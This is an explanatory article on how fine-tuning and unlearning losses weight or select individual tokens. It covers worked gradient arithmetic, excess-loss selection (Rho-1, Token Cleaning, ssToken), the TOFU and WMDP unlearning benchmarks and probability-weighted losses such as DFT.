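# Choosing which tokens a language model learns from in fine-tuning and unlearning

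## How a fine-tuning loss is built from tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions, write in a certain style or refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning with the sign of the training signal reversed can make a model less likely to produce particular content, which researchers call unlearning.

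In both fine-tuning and unlearning, the training signal comes from individual tokens. By default, every token of the training text has the same weight, whether it is a date, a surname or the word "the". A growing number of methods instead leave some tokens out or give them more or less weight.

### The token loss

Suppose a model has read the name in the invented sentence "Vera Lindqvist was born in Oslo in 1958", and treat each of the six remaining words as one token. "Oslo" and "1958" are knowledge tokens, because predicting them requires knowing something about Vera Lindqvist. The other four are fluency tokens, which grammar and general usage make more or less predictable. Whether or not the model knows the fact, it gives the fluency tokens, in order, the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.50. It gives "Oslo" 0.02 and "1958" 0.01 if it doesn't know the fact, and 0.90 and 0.85 if it does.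 These numbers are made up to keep the sums easy.

The token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The loss is 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, 3.91 for a probability of 0.02, and 0 for a probability of 1. For the model that has not learned the fact, the six losses add up to 10.98, of which "Oslo" and "1958" account for 8.52. For the model that has learned it, the total is 2.73.

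Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower this sum over all the examples. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, show that many of the newer variants keep the token loss and only multiply it by a token weight $w_t$. With a divisor $Z$ to set the overall scale, the general form is

$$L = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = -\log p_t .$$

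Ordinary fine-tuning sets every token weight $w_t$ to 1. Hard selection sets each weight to either 0 or 1, while soft weighting lets the weights vary continuously. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights, for instance by comparing the model's losses with those of a second model.

### The push on a token

The size of a token's loss does not directly give its influence on training. For that one needs the gradient. The last layer of the network produces a raw score, or logit, $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

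$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

For the actual next token $y$, the weighted loss is therefore

$$-w\log p_y = -w\,z_y + w\log\sum_u e^{z_u} .$$

The derivative of the weighted token loss with respect to the correct token's logit $z_y$ is $-w + w\,p_y$, or $-w(1-p_y)$. With respect to any other logit $z_v$, it is $w\,p_v$. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the correct token's logit up with strength $w(1-p_y)$ and each other logit down with strength $w\,p_v$. These pushes sum to zero. The derivation treats the weight as a constant. If the weight depends on $p_y$ and the training code differentiates through it, the derivative gains another term, so implementations usually stop the gradient from flowing through the weight.

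So the model that does not know the fact gets a push of 0.98 on "Oslo" and only 0.05 on the "in" before it.

The gradient stays roughly proportional to $1-p$ further back, in the parameters that training changes. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the size of a single token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds that are both proportional to $1-p$. They study reinforcement learning, where a factor derived from the reward replaces the token's weight. Because the bounds compound across layers, the gap between them may be wide, but the gradient norms the researchers measured in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed $1-p$ fairly closely.

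In the same experiment, when Yang and colleagues updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 moved more than when they trained on those high-probability tokens directly. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters. A token's push measures its contribution to an update, not how far its own probability will move.

### Training on a token, masking it, deleting it, suppressing it

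A developer can do four things with a token.

| Treatment | Weight | Can later predictions use the token? | Direct push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1 | Yes | Up, by 1 − p |
| Loss masking | 0 | Yes | None |
| Removal from the text | No loss term | No | None |
| Loss that lowers its probability | Negative, e.g. −1 | Yes | Down, by 1 − p |

Masking a token drops its loss but keeps it in the input. If a developer masks "Oslo" in "Vera Lindqvist was born in Oslo in 1958", the model still reads it and still learns to predict "in 1958" after it. If the developer deletes it, the model trains on "Vera Lindqvist was born in in 1958", which teaches it bad grammar. *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses masking for this reason, noting that web text contains many noisy tokens even after careful filtering, but that cutting them out can change what the text means. Its method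 feeds the whole sequence to the model and drops only the unwanted losses.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an experimental procedure called Response Tuning, which deletes the user's instruction and trains on the answer alone, so the model can learn only what answers look like. Ordinary instruction tuning also puts no loss on the instruction but keeps it in the input, so the model can also learn which answers go with which requests.

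Masking the instruction is the most familiar form of token selection, so familiar that many people would not call it that. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token is in the assistant's response and by 0 if it is in the user's prompt. The model still receives the prompt as input but is not trained to generate it.

It is unclear whether training only on the response, the usual choice, is best. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instruction as well, leaving out only fixed template tokens. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompts and responses separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models, covering five base models and three datasets. The usual setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) never had the best average score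 in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by about 6.5% on average. That figure probably overstates the advantage, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen on the same benchmarks used to score it. The gains were also very uneven. Six of the fifteen were above 10% and the rest were below 5%. Still, low-to-moderate prompt weights did well often enough to show that giving the prompt zero weight is only a convention.

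### What to divide by

The choice of divisor $Z$ can change the result of an experiment. Suppose a developer takes the model that does not know the fact and trains it only on "Oslo" and "1958". The two pushes add up to 1.97. Dividing by all six tokens gives 0.33, while dividing by the two selected tokens gives 0.99. The smaller divisor makes the update three times as large without changing its direction. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, keeps 20% of tokens, so the difference is fivefold. It runs both versions to separate the quality of the chosen tokens from the effect of a bigger step.

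Papers differ in what they divide the loss by. Lin and colleagues divide by the number of selected tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues divide by the number of tokens with a non-zero weight, so raising the prompt weight from zero to a tiny value adds the whole prompt to the divisor and shrinks each response token's contribution to the gradient. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) presents a method for choosing tokens to forget, in which the hard weights add up to the number of selected tokens and the soft weights add up to one. As the formulas stand, comparing the two variants therefore partly means comparing step sizes. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that hard selection changes the magnitude of the gradient and call this intentional.

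The optimiser reduces some of these effects. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) cautions that ratios between loss coefficients are not ratios between parameter updates under AdamW, the usual optimiser. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which largely cancels any factor that stays constant through a run. It does not cancel factors that change from batch to batch, or the balance between two loss terms. That balance matters in unlearning, where one term usually forgets and another preserves. Rescaling the weights so that they average 1 is a simple precaution. *PriFT* (2026), which proposes a weighting rule, repeated its comparison on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with this rescaling, and its two variants still outperformed the rival methods.

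Whether every token counts equally depends on what the summed loss is divided by. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of two sequences, of 5 and 10 tokens, in which the last token of each has a loss of 10 and every other token has a loss of 1. Averaging within each sequence first gives a batch loss of 2.35, while averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2. The first method gives a token in the short sequence twice the weight of one in the long sequence. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open fine-tuning recipe, describes a similar, unintended effect in a widely used software library, which averaged the loss separately within each small batch, so that tokens in batches with little text counted for more. *Tulu 3* switched to summing the losses and found that performance generally improved. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for that library, now describes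 a sum divided by the number of prediction targets.

### Unlearning and gradient ascent

Unlearning uses a forget set of text the model should unlearn and a retain set of text on which it should perform as well as before. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define the goals as greatly raising the loss on the forget set without raising it at all on everything else.

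The simplest method is gradient ascent, which trains on the forget set with every weight set to −1, so that each update raises the loss. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) credits Jang and colleagues with the first study of it in large language models. The method is attractive because it needs only examples of what to forget. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) points out that a developer who wants a model to stop giving harmful answers may have examples of those answers but none of good ones.

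A negative weight makes a token less likely, but the loss doesn't specify what the model should predict instead. With a weight of −1, the push lowers the forgotten token's logit by $1-p$ and raises every other logit in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse the less likely the suppressed token already is. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same signed pushes for reinforcement learning, where a bad outcome makes the factor multiplying the push negative.

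Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. It minimises the logarithm of a probability, which, as *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes, has no lower bound. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore counts as further progress, and the model drifts into gibberish. The push also grows as the probability falls. On "Oslo" in the knowing model, it starts at 0.10 and approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero, so it is strongest once the fact has already gone. Wang and colleagues trace excessive unlearning to the same source, which in their notation is a factor of $1/p$ on each token. In their measurements on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the harm to other data mirrored the forgetting in both size and timing. Later forget losses saturate, meaning that they push less on a token whose probability is already low.

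Another remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the retain set, so that the model keeps predicting that text well while the other term lowers the probability of the forget set. Most current methods include a retain term like this.

### TOFU and WMDP

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from two benchmarks. One, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), contains profiles of 200 invented authors, written by GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, computing the loss only on the answers, and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The pairs about those authors form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. Questions about real authors and world facts test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge. Because the 200 authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. A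 second model, fine-tuned without the forget set, provides the standard for perfect forgetting.

TOFU has two main scores. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the material that the model should keep, so a very low result on any one of them makes the whole score low. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a paraphrased right answer. The score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's truth ratios could have come from the model that was never trained on the forget set, and a high value means good forgetting. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well on both scores. Models often began to produce gibberish after two passes over the forget set. For example, one answer about an invented writer's career turned into "running running running". *Grokked Models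 are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed. However, TOFU's facts are tidy and recently taught, which may make them easier to isolate than facts learned from thousands of web pages.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, deals with that harder kind of knowledge. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave an earlier count of 4,157, which still circulates. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* gives counts of 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous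 material or leading up to it, so that the benchmark does not itself serve as a manual.

The forget set here is running text from the research papers behind the biology questions and from GitHub passages on offensive hacking. Most of its tokens are ordinary technical prose. With an early unlearning method of their own, Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, but its score on the virology questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. Further fine-tuning also restored the cybersecurity knowledge, so a low WMDP score right after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the model.

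### Where the push goes

The Lindqvist sentence shows why the choice of tokens matters more for forgetting than for learning. With all weights at 1, ordinary training pushes the tokens of the model that does not know the fact upwards. With all weights at −1, gradient ascent pushes the tokens of the knowing model downwards. The illustrative probabilities give these pushes:

| Token | p, fact unknown | Push up in training | p, fact known | Push down in ascent |
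|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| born | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1958 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 3.62 | | 1.90 |

In ordinary training, "Oslo" and "1958" receive 1.97 of the total push of 3.62, or about 54%, although they are only a third of the tokens. The push on a token shrinks as the model gets better at predicting it, so much of the selection happens automatically. At the start of gradient ascent, the same two tokens receive 0.25 of 1.90, or about 13%. The word "born" alone receives nearly three times as much as the two facts together, because a sentence about a person can continue in many ways after "was".

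Wu and Zhou object that uniform unlearning puts the same pressure on punctuation and articles as on facts. Judging by the arithmetic, the problem seems slightly different. A fluency token that the model is nearly certain of, like the first "in", gets almost no push, but early in gradient ascent the fluency tokens it is uncertain of outweigh a well-known fact. As all six probabilities fall towards zero, each push approaches 1 and the facts' share rises towards a third, but by then the model has had much training against ordinary English.

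Putting weight only on "Oslo" and "1958" applies the whole direct push to the facts, but it also makes the push much smaller at the start. The total falls from 1.90 to 0.25. Averaged over all six tokens, it falls from 0.32 to 0.04, or to 0.13 if the selective loss is divided by only its two tokens. A selective run at the same learning rate may therefore do less damage because it changes the model less, whichever tokens it picks. To show that the selection itself reduces damage, an experiment has to compare the two runs at the same degree of forgetting.

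## Scoring tokens by comparing two models

A reader can pick out "Oslo" and "1958" as the knowledge tokens in the Lindqvist sentence, but a developer with billions of tokens needs a score that a program can compute. A high token loss can mean that the model has something left to learn or that the token is impossible to predict, like a misprint or a serial number, so the loss alone is not enough. Comparing it with the loss of a second model, called the reference model, helps to distinguish the two cases.

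Lin and colleagues introduced this comparison for single tokens in large language models. They call the method selective language modelling, but later papers mostly call it Rho-1, after the models Lin's team trained with it. The team used it for continued pretraining, which means training an existing base model further on a large body of text. Other researchers have since applied it to fine-tuning.

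### Excess loss

The method has three steps. The developer first trains the reference model on a small, curated set of text of the kind the finished model should be good at. Next, the reference model reads the whole training corpus, and the developer records its loss on every token. Finally, the developer trains the main model on the corpus, and in each batch subtracts the recorded loss from the main model's current loss. The result is the excess loss:

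$$\Delta_t = \ell_t^{\text{main}} - \ell_t^{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{p_t^{\text{ref}}}{p_t^{\text{main}}} .$$

The tokens with the highest excess loss, the top $k$% of the batch, get a weight of 1 and all others get 0:

$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t^{\text{main}}}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Delta_t \text{ is in the top } k\%\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reference model affects only the weights. The main model never reads the curated text and does not copy the reference model's predictions.

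A token that the main model has already learned has a loss near zero. Since the reference loss cannot be negative, the token's excess loss is near zero or negative. A token that nobody could predict has a high loss under both models, and the two losses roughly cancel. The remaining tokens are those that the main model predicts badly and the reference model predicts well.

Suppose the reference model has read about Vera Lindqvist and the main model has not:

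| Token | p, main model | p, reference model | Loss, main | Loss, reference | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| born | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 0.51 | 3.40 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1958 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 3.69 |

With a budget of one third, the method selects "Oslo" and "1958". Ranking by the main model's loss would select the same two tokens, but only because the sentence contains no noise. Suppose the web page had a stray tracking code after "1958", and both models gave it a probability of 0.001. The code's loss would be 6.91, so ranking by loss with a budget of two tokens would select the code and "1958" and leave out "Oslo". Ranking by excess loss would still select "Oslo" and "1958", because the code's excess loss is zero.

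The ranking changes as the main model learns. Once its probabilities for the two facts reach 0.90 and 0.85, their excess losses are −0.41 and −0.75, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking. The program must still fill its budget, so if it ranked this sentence by itself, it would now select "born" and the second "in". Lin and colleagues describe ranking across a whole batch, which lets the program select tokens from other sentences instead, but some later tests of Rho-1 rank the tokens within each example.

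Measurements of individual tokens' losses during training motivated the method. Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens, then fitted a straight line to each token's losses. The fitted loss fell by more than 0.2 for only 26% of the tokens and rose by more than 0.2 for 12%. It stayed flat at a low level for 51% and at a high level for 11%. Many of the tokens whose losses fluctuated most came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographies, but some were ordinary conjunctions and punctuation marks, so a token with an erratic loss isn't necessarily worthless.

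### Why the difference is a sensible score

The score is older than its use on tokens. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, derived it for choosing whole training examples, mostly labelled images. They asked which example $x$, if the model trained on it, would most improve its predictions of a held-out set $H$. Retraining the model on every candidate would cost far too much, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Writing $D$ for the data the model has already seen, and leaving out the distinction between inputs and labels,

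$$\log p(H \mid D, x) - \log p(H \mid D) = \log p(x \mid D, H) - \log p(x \mid D) .$$

The left side is how much $x$ helps to predict the held-out set, and the right side is how much the held-out set helps to predict $x$. The right side is also the loss on $x$ of a model trained on $D$, minus the loss on $x$ of a model trained on both $D$ and $H$.

Three approximations make this practical. Ordinary gradient training replaces exact Bayesian inference, the second model trains on $H$ alone, and it can be much smaller than the main model. On Clothing-1M, a million web images with many wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps and ended 2 percentage points higher, using a small reference model that was only 62% accurate. The derivation covers selecting one example at a time. Selecting many at once assumes that each barely affects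 the others' scores, which seems less safe for neighbouring tokens in one sentence.

Mindermann and colleagues drew the held-out set from the same source as the training data. Lin and colleagues used curated text instead, so their score measures how much a token should help the model predict that text. A developer can make the difference measure something else by comparing other models. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a model with degraded safety to a model tuned for the task, and some unlearning methods use assistant models to find the tokens to forget.

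### How much of the gain comes from the curated text

For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of mathematics, some written by GPT models and some curated by people. They then continued training TinyLlama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on OpenWebMath, a corpus of about 14 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They compared selective training with ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens, keeping 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral. With a few worked examples in the prompt, selective training gave higher average accuracy on nine mathematics and science tests, by 16.5 points for TinyLlama (38.1% against 21.6%) and 10.4 points for Mistral (66.2% against 55.8%).

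These gains are very large for a method that changes only which tokens count toward the loss. But the reference model had learned from curated mathematics that the baseline never saw, and its scores carried some of that information into the selection. The main comparison lacks a fairer baseline trained on both the curated text and all of OpenWebMath. The advantage also shrank to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the large one when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same 69,000 worked solutions, though they used a slightly different set of tests. We would expect this if token selection had already given the models some of the benefit of training on good examples.

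The closest test of this is an experiment without curated text, in which Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself. They dropped the tokens on which it had a high loss or a high entropy, meaning that its prediction was spread over many tokens. The best version kept 60% of tokens and raised TinyLlama's average on six tests by 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%. On the same tests, training on tokens selected with the curated reference model gained 22.6 points over ordinary training. The scoring rule also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curated text. Still, Lin and colleagues suggest that without curated data the gain comes mainly from filtering out noise, and that gain was only about a seventh as large. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on steering the model towards the curated text.

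The choice of reference model also matters. When Lin and colleagues used TinyLlama as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average score rose by only 0.9 points, from 43.5% to 44.4%. In the mathematics runs, training on selected tokens significantly raised the loss on unselected ones. Lin and colleagues saw no harm from this, but suggest adding an ordinary loss on general text and code to prevent overfitting. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and note that very large models may learn to ignore useless tokens without token selection.

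### Fine-tuning and the comparison with random selection

Fine-tuning is a harder test because the base model already writes fluently and developers have usually filtered the examples. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) treats token selection as a problem of wrong labels, because ordinary fine-tuning labels every response token as worth learning and some of those labels are mistakes. It scores tokens by excess loss, but uses the base model before fine-tuning in place of the main model, so the scores can be computed once, before training starts. It then ranks all the tokens in the dataset together, so a poor example can lose all its tokens and a good one can keep nearly all. Ranking within each example would remove the same share from both.

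Pang and colleagues also derive a condition for when selection should help. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels when every token counts, $\hat\eta$ the share after selection, $M$ the number of tokens and $r$ the fraction kept. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, selection has the better error bound if

$$\eta - \hat\eta \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt r}-1\right).$$

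For ten million tokens, $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is about 0.0003. By this formula, a developer loses almost nothing by discarding 40% of the tokens, and any real reduction in wrong labels outweighs that loss. But the proof assumes that tokens are independent of one another, and they aren't, so discarding data probably does more harm than the formula implies. The formula also can't be used to determine whether a given score reduces the wrong labels.

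Comparing the scores with random selection tests whether they help. If masking a random 40% of tokens does as well as masking the 40% with the lowest scores, the scores add nothing. Three groups have run this control. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 examples from five instruction datasets, with a reference model trained on 10,000 of them, and report an average over seven general benchmarks. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, followed the same recipe with more models and report an average over ten. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, fine-tuned on 40,000 mathematics examples and report scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged over three runs of each method. Pang and colleagues tested two versions of Token Cleaning, and the table gives the better one, as Qin and colleagues do.

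| Study | Base model | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
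| Qin and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 22.9 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | 49.4 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 48.1 |

Rho-1 beats random selection by more than a point in seven of the ten rows, so the excess loss does carry information about which tokens matter. It scores about the same as random selection in the other three, which use Mistral and the two Qwen 2.5 models. Rho-1 does much less well against ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens. It wins by more than a point in only four rows, all with the same two Llama models and the same pool of data, and loses by more than a point in three. Dropping tokens mostly lowered scores on MATH, where the training examples closely match the test.

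An average gain can also come mostly from one benchmark. In Qin and colleagues' tests of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, Rho-1 beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1.3 points across ten benchmarks. About 85% of that gain comes from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, where the score rises from 39.5 to 50.5. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, falls slightly.

The evidence that selective training preserves what the model could already do may be stronger. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the smaller Llama's average on four other benchmarks from 45.5 to 40.8, while Rho-1 left it at 44.9. But random selection left it at 45.3, so training this model on fewer tokens seems to have been enough, regardless of which tokens were chosen. On Gemma, by contrast, random selection lowered the average from 50.3 to 45.8, while Rho-1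 left it at 50.1. On Qwen 3.5, ordinary fine-tuning preserved more than either Rho-1 or random selection.

### What the reference model does not know

A high reference loss can mean that a token is unpredictable or that the reference model has not learned to predict it. Suppose the reference model was not trained on any text about Vera Lindqvist and assigns "Oslo" and "1958" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the same as the main model does. Their excess losses are then zero, the lowest in the sentence. The method therefore selects "born" and the second "in", and the main model does not train on either fact.

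Pang and colleagues found a practical case of this when they replaced their reference model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model that its developer had already fine-tuned. It scored far higher than the original reference on MMLU (68.2 against 56.9) and far lower on TyDiQA (21.6 against 41.2). With Rho-1, the switch left the trained model's MMLU score almost unchanged, at 57.0 instead of 57.1, but lowered its TyDiQA score from 53.6 to 39.4, below the 47.0 reached with random selection. The more capable model was therefore a worse reference for this purpose, as its weakness on TyDiQA carried over to the trained model but its strength on MMLU did not. Pang and colleagues suspect that the larger model, despite its greater overall ability, was no better on the kind of text in their dataset.

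Curated data may also contain errors. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) criticizes loss-based selection for assuming a noise-free guiding dataset, which is rarely available in fine-tuning.

Research on privacy gives the clearest evidence that a high reference loss also marks new information. In *Surprise Masking*, a study from OpenAI, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) masked short spans of text to which a public reference model assigned low probability. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on coding conversations, most of which contained one of a hundred invented private values, such as account IDs and recovery credentials. They then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. After ordinary training, the model reproduced 66.3% of the values at least approximately. With the strictest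 masking, it reproduced 2.3% and still learned the coding tasks. When the same number of tokens were masked at random, it reproduced between 66% and 80%.

Tyagi and colleagues use the reference loss alone, but the excess loss would also rank these values low, because neither model can predict them at the start. This is useful when the new information is a password, but it keeps the model from learning new facts that the developer wants it to know.

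### Selections that reinforce themselves

With a fixed reference model, a selection mistake in one batch tends to correct itself. If the method skips "1958", the token's loss stays high and so does its excess loss, so the method will probably select it the next time the sentence comes up. Methods that update the reference model during training can lose this property.

One version of Token Cleaning does so deliberately. It splits the data into five parts and trains a first reference model on all the tokens of one part. That model chooses the tokens of the second part, trains on them, chooses the tokens of the third, and so on, and the last reference model is the final model. Pang and colleagues warn of a "Matthew effect", in which the model chooses well and improves where the first reference model is good, but chooses badly and gets worse where it is poor. Over four rounds with the 3-billion-parameter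 Llama, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1 and TyDiQA rose from 50.1 to 56.4, while MMLU fell from 57.3 to 56.2. The pattern fits the warning, but a drop of about one point, back to the base model's score, is weak evidence that bad choices compound. This version still had the best average of all the methods on both Llama models.

Qin and colleagues do without a separate reference model. Their method, ssToken, compares the main model with an earlier copy of itself and prefers the tokens on which it has improved most:

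$$\text{REL}_t = \ell_t^{\text{earlier}} - \ell_t^{\text{main}} .$$

At the start the two copies are identical, so every score is zero and the choice is close to random. Suppose the first selection includes "Oslo" but not "1958", and training raises the probability of "Oslo" from 0.02 to 0.10. Its score is now 1.61. The score of "1958" is still about zero, unless training on "Oslo" also raised its probability, so the next selection favours "Oslo" again. Scoring by excess loss would rank "1958" first instead.

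This does not seem to be a serious problem in practice. Qin and colleagues add a second score, the share of a response token's attention that goes to the prompt, which is informative from the first step. The combined method had the highest average on all four of their models, 0.8 to 2.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning. The loss comparison alone also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the three model sizes where they tested it.

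### The cost of the second model

Scoring tokens this way requires training a reference model and running it over the whole corpus. Lin and colleagues leave this out when they say that selection adds no computation during pretraining because the main model computes its own losses anyway. As Qin and colleagues point out, masked tokens still pass through the model as context, so a run that drops 40% of its losses takes about as long as an ordinary one. A fair test therefore has to count all the computation the selective method uses.

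Rho-1 has done poorly in tests of that kind. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch. With the same computing budget, its 124-million-parameter models averaged 38.53% on nine benchmarks with Rho-1 and 38.52% with ordinary training. The paper's own method needs no reference model, yet took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach a loss that ordinary training reached in 5.3. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as that method. These runs had no specialised target like the mathematics tests, so they are weak evidence about steering a model towards curated text, but they are evidence against excess loss as a general way to speed up training.

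Selecting whole examples takes more compute, because the main model has to score many candidates that it then discards. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), which applied the approach of Mindermann and colleagues to language models, counts the extra work as a pass of both models over the large candidate batch at every step. Mindermann and colleagues argue that extra machines can do the scoring in parallel, and that one reference model can serve many runs, as theirs did for 40 runs of each of five network designs.

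*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested whether the extra computation was the only obstacle. It trained 120-million-parameter BERT models, an older type of language model that fills in hidden words, for a fixed number of hours on a single graphics card. With a 24-hour limit that excluded time spent on the reference model, example selection reached a validation loss of 2.16, compared with 2.10 for ordinary training. A second experiment excluded all the time spent on selection, although selection made the actual run about 5.3 times as long. With a 12-hour limit, selection then gave a slightly better loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) but a slightly worse average score on a set of language-understanding tasks (77.2 against 77.8).

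## Weighting tokens by the model's own confidence

Comparing two models only works if the second model has learned the right things. Another group of methods uses only the model's own prediction at each token. Training already computes this prediction, so weighting the tokens takes almost no extra compute. Some methods use the probability of the actual next token, some use the entropy (how spread out the whole prediction is), and some use both.

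Most of these methods give less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, even though it might be expected to learn most from them. The argument is that a pretrained model has already learned a great deal, so many of these tokens are mistakes, odd phrasings or one of several equally good ways to continue.

### Multiplying the loss by the probability

The best-known method is Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token:

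$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t .$$

Here sg (stop gradient) marks the weight as a constant.

The stated reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning can be written in this form. Suppose the model samples a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the training data and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is divided by the token's probability. On average, this gives the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. Wu, Zhou and colleagues regard the division as a flaw because it makes the reward for an unlikely token very large. Multiplying the loss by the probability cancels the division. But the division only makes up for how rarely the model samples that token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, which never exceeds 1, so the danger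 of exploding gradients seems overstated.

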